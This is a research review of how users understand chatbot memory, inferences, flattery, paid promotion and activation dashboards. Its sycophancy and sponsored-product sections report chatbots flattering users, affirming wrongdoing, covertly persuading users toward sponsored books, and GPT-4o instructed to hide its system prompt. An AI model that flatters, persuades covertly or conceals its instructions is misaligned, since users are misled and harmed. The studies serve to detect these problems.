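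Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole, which So and colleagues call a design provocation. They leave usability tests and larger studies of behaviour to future work. They expect critics to object that odd metaphors will confuse people or reduce trust. They reply that some friction can be useful, citing earlier research in which showing people several answers reduced overreliance on AI.

That research supports only part of the proposal. Seeing several answers to the same question lets users check whether the model contradicts itself, which can help them decide whether to believe it. A fire represents energy use, but users could understand that and still be unable to predict which answers are wrong. The clapping employee might make people doubt every answer equally, as the randomly placed hedges did.

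Dreyfuss and Raux's black box comes closer to testing the basic idea, though only in a simple task. A useful next experiment would give people the same language model behind an ordinary chat window, a plain box or one of the new metaphors. Participants would predict when it will succeed or fail, then decide which tasks to give it.

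## What users think a chatbot infers and remembers about them

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found personal health information in about 21% of them. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the conversations. A chatbot may still have access to what a user typed months earlier, and it can infer things from it that the user never stated. A user who misunderstands this may delete a conversation but leave its contents stored, or disguise a harmless detail but miss a revealing one.

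### Where the information comes from

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish a note to their manager: "I woke up with a fever again, but I can still send the client handoff tonight." *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar note to distinguish what a system remembers from what it infers. A chatbot could get information about the user from the note above in four ways.

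| Source | What the note could yield | Where the user could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The fever, the manager and tonight's deadline | In the chat |
| Stored memory | An entry such as "has recurring fevers" | In the memory settings, if the product lists it |
| Search of past conversations | The note itself, weeks later, when the user mentions feeling ill | In the chat history, and perhaps in a link under the reply |
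| Unwritten inference | A possible long-term illness, or pressure to work while sick | Nowhere |

A model can infer things about a user without a memory feature. It can combine one message with general knowledge about workplaces and illness, and the conclusion may affect the reply without appearing in it. Researchers can sometimes detect such a conclusion in the model's activations. A product can also store an inference as a memory, but most memories seem to stay close to what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judged that 84% of 2,050 ChatGPT memories were based directly on the conversation. A list of memories therefore mostly shows users what they have told the chatbot, and much less of what a model could conclude from it.

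### Guessing what a model can infer

In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can anticipate what a language model will infer from a text. In June and July 2025, 240 American adults each read four short texts and rated how likely a model was to infer eight attributes from each: age, place of birth, location, education, income, occupation, relationship status and sex. The researchers drew the texts from 32 artificial online comments, which they chose from a dataset that records what models can reliably infer from each comment. They treated one attribute in each comment as inferable.

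On average, participants spotted the inferable attribute 48% of the time. Guessing at random would have given a 40% success rate, because two of the five possible answers, which ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely", counted as a yes. Location and relationship status were the easiest to spot, at over 60%, and occupation was the hardest, at 21%. Only 8% of participants spotted the attribute in all four texts, and 14% missed it in all four.

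A high score on this measure could just reflect suspicion, since a person who always answered "very likely" would score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated another score that also rewards ruling attributes out:

score = ½ × (1 if the person spots the inferable attribute, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the other seven attributes ruled out)

Someone who identifies the attribute and correctly rules out three of the other seven scores ½ + ½ × 3/7 = 0.71. Participants averaged 0.58, which the researchers compare with 0.40 for random answers. That baseline is low because a neutral answer always counts as wrong. A person who guessed but never chose the neutral answer would average 0.50, whether they mostly said yes or no. The participants did only slightly better than that.

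The scoring may also have been too strict. In one comment, the writer says that turning 30 was fine and that people "respected me driving them around more". Only the writer's occupation, taxi driver, counted as inferable, so participants who thought a model could infer the writer's age lost marks. When occupation was the right answer, participants chose age most often.

Frequent chatbot users did not score clearly better than occasional ones. This makes sense if replies seldom reveal what the model has inferred, because users then get little feedback on their guesses.

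### Trying to hide the clue

After each set of ratings, the researchers told participants which attribute a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent this without changing its meaning. When tested on the model, the rewrites blocked the inference in only 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded in 50% and kept closer to the original wording. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages, found something to remove in 78% of the comments and blocked the inference in at most 24% of those.

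When people rewrote comments to hide personal information, they often changed the wording but left the clue in place. One comment described how an MBA had opened doors for the writer, "career-wise & personally". A participant deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", and the model still inferred the writer's level of education. Another replaced "MBA" with "my degree", which hid it. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful, while making a detail vaguer or more general worked more often.

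Although the participants knew which attribute to hide, which ordinary users usually don't, they failed nearly three times out of four. Telling people what a model can infer is therefore not enough to let them prevent the inference. Low motivation may have contributed, because the comments were not about the participants themselves. After learning what a model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four attributes they were shown, while 28% were not concerned about any.

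Software could reword users' messages instead, but asking ChatGPT to disguise a message means sending it the original. Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that would predict what ChatGPT might remember from a message and suggest safer wording before the user sends it. By their own measure, over 94% of its suggestions prevented the unwanted conclusion while preserving the user's intent. But its predictions only roughly matched ChatGPT's actual memories, scoring about 60% on a measure of similarity in meaning.

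### Seeing inferences from one's own chats

Monteiro and colleagues showed people what a model could infer about them. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to a tool called the Reflective Layer, which used up to four of the user's messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations. One language model extracted facts from the messages, and the tool combined related facts into inferences. For example, it might infer an income of $180,000 to $250,000 from the fact that someone works as a software engineer at Google. Participants could trace each inference back to the messages behind it.

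The tool sorted the inferences into six categories: identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each participant picked one inference from each category, and the tool added the one it rated most sensitive among the rest. This produced 215 ratings, because one participant was missing an inference. The selection favoured striking and sensitive inferences, so the results do not describe typical ones.

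Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0 out of 5. Afterwards, they reported feeling far more interested (4.3 out of 5) than upset (1.7). But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Surprise had a large effect on comfort. Comfort ratings averaged 4.8 for inferences that people found neither intrusive nor surprising, 3.2 for those they found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.7 for those they found both. A more accurate mental model might have made some of these inferences less disturbing, because users would have been less surprised by them. It would not have helped with all of them. For example, one participant objected to an accurate inference from legal records related to gender identity because of the political climate.

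Some accurate inferences also seemed inappropriate for the system to have. Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for it to have. Many wanted the system to take into account why they had typed something. One had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting for business, and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Another had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the applicant.

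People's comfort with an inference also depended on who would use it, averaging 3.8 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. People were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests.

Because of these objections, they wanted controls to correct false inferences, withhold some true ones from other companies, make temporary ones expire and approve any transfer to a third party. Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing users each new inference with the messages behind it, so they can accept or reject it before the chatbot uses it. They acknowledge that this would take effort and that permission requests at every step could overwhelm users.

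These results depend on participants' own judgements of how accurate the inferences were. Springer and colleagues' E-meter study showed that people can accept random readings of their moods, and Monteiro's participants did not see inferences from a stranger's chats for comparison. Many of them might have thought a vague statement about work pressure was right.

The display could also mislead people about ChatGPT. The researchers' tool produced the inferences, and the study can't show whether ChatGPT would make or keep the same ones. When one participant saw the tool's inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Someone could leave the study with a better idea of what a language model can infer, but also with an unsupported belief that OpenAI already had those inferences on file.

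### What ChatGPT lists and what deletion does

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* listed five sources that ChatGPT may use to personalise replies, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, stored files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. An older version of the memory feature keeps a list of separate entries, while the newer one keeps a continually updated summary.

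Neither ChatGPT's summary nor the "Sources" panel under a reply shows everything that can influence the reply. According to OpenAI, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The panel may link to a chat or email that contributed to the reply, but may not show every factor. ChatGPT can also add remembered details to a web search, such as the user's location when they ask for a restaurant. Even with Memory off, it can use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

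Deletion is just as easy to misunderstand, because the same information may be stored in several places. If the user from the earlier example wants to delete what ChatGPT has stored about the fever, each control removes only part of it.

| Action in ChatGPT | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the chat | Removes the original note | A saved memory made from it |
| Delete the saved memory | Removes the entry | The note in past chats, and a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
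| Select "Don't mention this again" | Reduces references to the fever | The original note |
| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | Removes what the summary shows and turns Memory off | Past chats, which may produce new memories if Memory is on again later |
| Use a temporary chat next time | Creates no new memories | Existing memories, which it can use unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" |

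"Don't mention this again" seems the most likely to mislead, because a user who no longer sees any reference to the fever could reasonably assume that the information is gone. To remove it fully, they have to delete it everywhere it appears. Google describes a similar rule for Gemini, whose users must both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that supplied the information.

Users may also misunderstand who decides what to save. Another OpenAI help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The main page adds that ChatGPT may save useful context on its own. Dash and colleagues found no explicit request behind 96% of the memories in data from 80 users, most of them in the United States and Europe. Zaman and Hoque report over 95% for a much larger group.

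Both teams looked for words such as "remember" and "store" in the user's message, so they would have missed requests worded differently, arguably including "From now on, use metric units." But users could be said to be in charge of what the chatbot remembers only if most of the cases without those words were requests of this kind.

The stored entries included sensitive information. Although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save such details unless asked, 35% of participants in Dash and colleagues' study had health information in their saved memories. A language model labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, so the 35% figure is also approximate. Zaman and Hoque found that memories tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting traits. For example, "a fever again" might become "has recurring fevers". Both audits covered individual saved entries, so they do not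 show how accurate or complete the newer summary is.

### How Claude's list differs

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the memory summary in its chatbot Claude for most users. The announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes the replacement as a list of short files, one for each topic, which users can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health or religious beliefs. Users who allow Claude to save them see a notice each time it does.

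OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary is incomplete, while Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the list contains everything Claude remembers. If so, users can find and correct any stored memory. But "remembers" covers only one of the four sources. On paid plans, Claude can also search past conversations, which users can turn on or off separately. With the default settings, the fever should not appear in the list, but Claude could still find it by searching for the note. The search appears as a step in the conversation, with links to the chats it used, so the user may notice it.

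The rule for deletion changed along with the list. In the older version, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from Claude's memory. In the new version, memories remain after the user deletes the conversation that produced them. A user who learned the old rule now has an inaccurate mental model, unless they noticed the change.

These are the company's own descriptions. The audits of ChatGPT show why independent checks are useful. They found that saving was usually automatic and that sensitive details were common. A similar audit of Claude could compare the topic list with what Claude uses in its replies.

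### What users believe about memory

Help pages can correct misunderstandings only among the people who read them. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds stored text relevant to a request and adds it to the model's context.

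One group believed that memory ended with the conversation. One participant said, "the LLM's memory can only be maintained in the same dialogue window." People who believe this may open a new chat to get a fresh start. The belief is correct for a chatbot without a memory feature, and some of them probably formed it while using one, but it is wrong for ChatGPT with Memory on.

Others thought that the company added their conversations to the model's training data, and some worried that private details could reach other users. They were confusing saved memories, which enter only one person's context, with training, which changes the model for everyone. The worry about training has some basis, though, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns off a separate setting. Turning off Memory does not prevent this.

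Some participants, often those with technical experience, held a third view, that the chatbot summarised conversations or picked out important points and stored them separately. This view came closest to how saved memories work. Many participants had no clear view. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function, and even an AI researcher among them had never used it. The interviews show the range of beliefs, but interviews with 18 young people from one country can't show how common each belief is.

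People outside this group also misunderstand deletion. Wang and colleagues, in their survey on inference, cite research in which many people had mistaken expectations about what happens when they delete data or opt out of training, and few used the privacy controls that chatbots offered.

### Which companies receive the data

A user may understand well what a chatbot remembers and still be wrong about who has the information. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 21 Americans tried to book a New York hotel with two chatbots, using invented personal details. Gemini used Google's own hotel service to search, and ChatGPT used an extension from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their data had gone.

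The drawings showed four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot.

| Role of the chatbot | Path of the user's data | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player: handles the booking with the company's help | User → chatbot → parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium: passes details to the company, which does the work | User → chatbot → parent company → hotel service | 4 | 0 |
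| Representation: is the same thing as the company | User → parent company, sometimes → hotel service | 4 | 0 |
| Agent: deals directly with the hotel service | User → chatbot → hotel service | 9 | 21 |

None of the 21 participants included OpenAI in their drawings of ChatGPT, although OpenAI runs the service and stores its chats. Twelve of them included Google in their drawings of Gemini. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT and trusted it more. They also had fewer concerns about it than about Gemini, even though an additional company was involved with their details.

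Google's reputation may explain part of this. One participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's past privacy problems, while another trusted it because Google was familiar. Some participants may also have written "ChatGPT" to mean both the chatbot and its maker. The two tasks also differed because ChatGPT could not complete a hotel booking at the time, so participants saw a screenshot of a successful one. The interviews therefore don't show that people trust a chatbot more because they leave the company out of their mental model of it.

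They do suggest a reason for caution about Monteiro's finding that people are more comfortable with the AI company than with outside firms. Monteiro and colleagues asked about each recipient by name, but in ordinary use, people may feel comfortable because they have not thought of the AI company as a recipient. A memory page could name the companies that have access to each item, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description of its page mentions this.

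### Whether a partial list helps

A list of memories should correct the belief that a chatbot forgets everything when the window closes, but it may also lead users to think the chatbot has no other information about them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what they believed before.

Suppose a chatbot can draw on 40 details about a person, but the summary on its settings page shows 25. A user who thought it kept nothing, and now believes it has those 25, is wrong about 15 details instead of 40. A user who correctly assumed it could draw on all 40, but now takes the summary as complete, goes from being wrong about none to being wrong about 15. Both users now have the same inaccurate mental model, and both can cite the settings page as evidence for it.

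None of these studies tested whether people assume such a summary is complete. Related evidence suggests that some may, while others may believe the system has more information than it lists. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which seeing a privacy dashboard made people less concerned, which would be a problem if the dashboard left out the most sensitive items. Kulesza's participants had a full list of their music recommender's inputs but still believed it had information that it did not.

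Researchers could test whether users think a chatbot's memory page is complete by asking them which details the chatbot can use. They would ask about details on the page, details that appear only in old chats, details a model could infer, and details the user never revealed. Users who say yes only to the details on the page think it is complete, while those who say yes to all four kinds have become suspicious without learning which details the chatbot can use.

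In the meantime, companies could show users that a chatbot can draw on more than its memory page lists, without listing everything. For example, a note above the page's 25 entries might say that the chatbot can also search 310 past chats and one connected mailbox. Companies could easily keep these counts accurate, and users would know where else to look before assuming that something is gone. The counts would not cover inferences, because a model can draw a new one from the same messages whenever a user asks a new question.

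## Whether users notice flattery and paid influence

Someone who knows exactly what a chatbot has stored about them may still misjudge why it gives a particular answer. It may be flattering them when it takes their side in a quarrel, or recommending a brand of shoe because a company has paid for the promotion, while they assume it has weighed the facts on their behalf. Researchers call the flattery sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and praise them even when they are wrong.

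### What a chatbot can be said to intend

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend, and the chatbot replies that the user did nothing wrong. Training may have left the model with a tendency to agree. The company that offers the chatbot (the operator) may have instructed it to agree in the system prompt. Or the company may earn more when users enjoy the conversation and come back. People might say in any of these cases that the chatbot "intends" to please, though none of them requires the chatbot to want anything.

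OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, yet in April 2025 the company released a model that flattered its users. An operator's instructions can also override a model's usual behaviour. In an experiment for *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to instruct GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to disclose its instructions. A user could have an accurate mental model of GPT-4o in general and still be wrong about this chatbot.

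Users can test whether a chatbot tends to agree with them by asking it about both sides of a question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, then whether they are getting shorter. A sycophantic chatbot is likely to agree both times. This test can't show whether the agreement comes from training or from the system prompt. Commercial aims are even harder to detect, because a paid recommendation may look just like an honest one.

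### How training on approval produces flattery

In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write replies to a request, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can produce flattery. Suppose that 60% of users would approve of a correct reply that contradicts them, and 80% would approve of a wrong reply that agrees with them. Correctness has weight w in the score and approval has the rest:

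correct reply: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.6

agreeable reply: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 0.8

With w at 0.2, the correct reply scores 0.68 and the wrong one 0.64. With w at 0.1, the correct reply scores 0.64 and the wrong one 0.72, so training starts to favour the wrong reply. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore produce flattery that nobody at the company wanted. This can happen without the model having approval as a goal, because the score depends partly on approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* suggests such a goal when it describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval.

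### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 describes a similar shift. The company had made several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

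Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, so the company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

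People who examined models at length thus noticed something that users' approval did not show. Ordinary users also had little reason to look for a change, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. This is the company's own account. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but the account does not show how many of them noticed the flattery.

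Some users notice flattery and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them. About 1.3% reported that it had damaged trust, while other users welcomed it. These figures don't measure how often people notice flattery, since those who miss it wouldn't post about it.

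### Flattery in personal conflicts

For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but on average the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

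The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot, which replied eight times.

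| Effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
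| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattery also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read flattering replies, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had read critical ones.

Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. They may have given the adviser's approval more weight because they saw it as a neutral judgment.

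The table compares approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some participants in the live chat may also have been right about their own conflict, in which case the flattering chatbot's verdict was correct.

People who thought an AI system had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than people who thought a human had, but the flattery affected their judgement of the conflict just as much. Labelling a reply as AI-written may therefore lower people's opinion of it without reducing its influence on them.

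### Flattery in political discussions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total and includes a neutral comparison. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to validate participants' views on gun control, to challenge them, or neither. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. The third added Claude and Gemini.

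*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot raised people's certainty by about 4 percentage points and the extremity of their views by 2.7, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.3. These effects on opinion were small. But people viewed the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. People seem to have judged a chatbot's bias partly by whether it disagreed with them.

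The third experiment suggests why users find flattery hard to spot. The researchers separated chatbots that gave facts from those that only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's views, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. A user who watches for compliments could therefore miss what is changing their mind. Even if every fact in a reply were true, the user would still need to know which facts the chatbot had left out.

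These chatbots had instructions to flatter users. The evidence on ordinary chatbots is mixed. In Rathje's first experiment, GPT-4o without such instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme. But in an experiment with 557 people, Batista and Griffiths found that an unmodified chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as one told to flatter them.

### Warnings about flattery

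Lawmakers in California and New York have considered warning labels for chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues tested three such labels on 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict with the same kind of flattering chatbot that Cheng's team had used. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The first label stated only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned that this harms relationships and well-being.

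The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their interest in using it again. Neither warning reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The effect was uneven, as a rough comparison with Cheng's live chat shows. The table gives differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. The first column is estimated from the confidence intervals Cheng's team published.

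| | Flattering chatbot compared with critical one | Warning about flattery compared with no label | Warning about flattery and harm compared with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

On these figures, the shorter warning removed about two-thirds of the extra trust but only about an eighth of the extra certainty. These fractions are approximate because the two experiments were separate. The data are also consistent with the shorter warning reducing certainty by up to 0.19 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance would matter.

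Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's deliberate assessment of a chatbot, while flattery may work by making them feel understood and cared for. Neither warning changed those feelings. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study of political discussions in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattery causes.

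A warning might fail even with a user who reasons perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is. This user could still become convinced of something false. If the chatbot flattered too much, the user soon noticed that its replies followed the user's own messages and became sceptical. More moderate flattery was harder to detect. The simulated user was an idealised reasoner, but a permanent banner leaves real users with the same problem, because it can't show which replies are flattery. A score for each reply could in principle show this, if it was accurate.

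The experiment also doesn't show whether the warnings improved anyone's mental model. People may have trusted the chatbot less because they understood that it would take anyone's side, or only because they thought less of it. To find out, researchers could ask participants what the chatbot would tell the other person in the conflict. Someone who understood the warning should predict that it would take that person's side too.

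### Sponsored products in a conversation

Paid influence is easier to study than flattery, because researchers can decide which products are sponsored and check whether people notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books to the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

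| How the product promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

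Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first had little effect, even in a chat. People chose them much more often when the model generated arguments for them, and this increase did not differ significantly among the five models.

For the detection score, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. With the chatbot told to persuade, 22.3% noticed something, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

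0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%

People who suspected promotion could usually identify the promoted books, but most never suspected it. Hiding the promotion made it less persuasive, though it still worked considerably better than placing the books first.

The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average, and choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. When participants could swap their book for $1, those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. In a real shop, the products with the largest advertising budgets might be worse or more expensive, and the same persuasion would cost customers money.

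### Whether "Sponsored" labels help

People chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the warning and the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

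Labelling every sponsored book in the interface doubled the detection score, but only to 35%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with bias in the chatbot. Someone might understand that a publisher had paid for a book's place in the list and still take the chatbot's praise of it as independent advice.

Participants' later choices support this reading. The researchers told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, then let them decide again whether to keep their book. In the labelled group, the share who kept it fell by 5 percentage points, about as much as in the two groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them without labels. If the labels had already conveyed what the chatbot was doing, the drop should have been smaller. It might also reflect annoyance at taking part in an experiment on manipulation.

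Users may also miss a label on an ad. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers, and had 179 Americans use it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Depending on the group, the chatbot had no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a "Sponsored" button in the corner, and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. About half of the participants shown the button did not notice it, and almost none clicked it. In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but many did not recognise them as advertising.

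People rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible and helpful when it showed unlabelled ads than when it showed none, and some mistook the advertisers' links for sources. Ratings were lower when the ads were labelled. These comparisons are uncertain because each group had about 30 people, but the label, like the warnings about flattery, seems to have reduced trust in the chatbot without making most people aware of what it was doing.

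The two experiments suggest that the position of an ad matters as much as its label. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies were testing sponsored content in chatbots by April 2026, although some had earlier called it a last resort. A label can mark exactly what the advertiser paid for if the ad is kept outside the answer. But when the model promotes a product in its own words, the payment may also affect which alternatives it mentions and how it describes them, which a label on the product does not show.

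In Tang and colleagues' experiment, participants who wanted to know about the ads or get rid of them mostly asked the chatbot instead of clicking the button. GPT-4o tended to drop the ads when participants complained, while GPT-3.5 struggled to. The researchers suggest building ad controls into the conversation, where people look for them. Users would still have to rely on the chatbot's account of its own instructions, and an operator can tell it to keep those instructions secret.

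## A dashboard that shows the chatbot's model of the user

Users who ask a chatbot why it gave an answer have only its own explanation to rely on. Some researchers have instead tried measuring the language model's activations during the conversation and showing users the results on a dashboard. Such a display could include what the model infers about the user but doesn't write down, which a memory page leaves out.

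### The case for instruments

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots, like cars and ovens, need gauges because people can use them more safely when they know what is happening inside. They conjectured that neural networks contain models of parts of the world that people can interpret, and that simplified readings of these models would help users. Two of these models should matter in almost any chatbot. The user model represents the person the chatbot is talking to, and the system model represents the chatbot itself, including whether it is producing fiction or fact.

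The idea came from a conversation in Portuguese, in which speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal event, and it used masculine forms for her. When she mentioned a dress, it switched to feminine ones. In English, she would not have seen the change. The switch doesn't prove that ChatGPT has a user model, because any system that copies patterns from its training text would tend to use feminine forms after a mention of a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that ChatGPT had an internal feature for gender, but they had not looked for one and called their argument "tentative and untested".

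They did not expect the readings to be perfect. A Tesla's screen shows the car's estimate of the road around it. At a stop light, the neighbouring cars on the screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the estimate can be wrong. A chatbot's gauge that wavered between "adult" and "child" could similarly prompt the user to clarify their age. They also warned that some accurate readings would be unwelcome, such as a low estimate of a programmer's skill.

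In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the case for dashboards, now with some evidence that such readings were feasible. They argued that a few important readings may be enough, without a full account of the model. Instruments can also improve control, as the altimeter did for pilots, and lead to standards, since a speed limit works best when drivers have speedometers. One objection is that people trying to get harmful text out of a chatbot could watch the gauges to see which messages bring them closer. Viégas and Wattenberg expect the benefits to outweigh this risk but have no data on either.

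The comparison with cars has a weakness. Engineers designed the Tesla's model of the road, so they know what each number in it stands for, and a mechanic can check a fuel gauge by measuring the fuel. Nobody designed a language model's model of the user, so anyone who wants to display it has to find it first, and they can't check the display by measuring that model directly.

### How TalkTuner reads the user model

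*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype that displays a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, because the researchers needed access to the model's activations.

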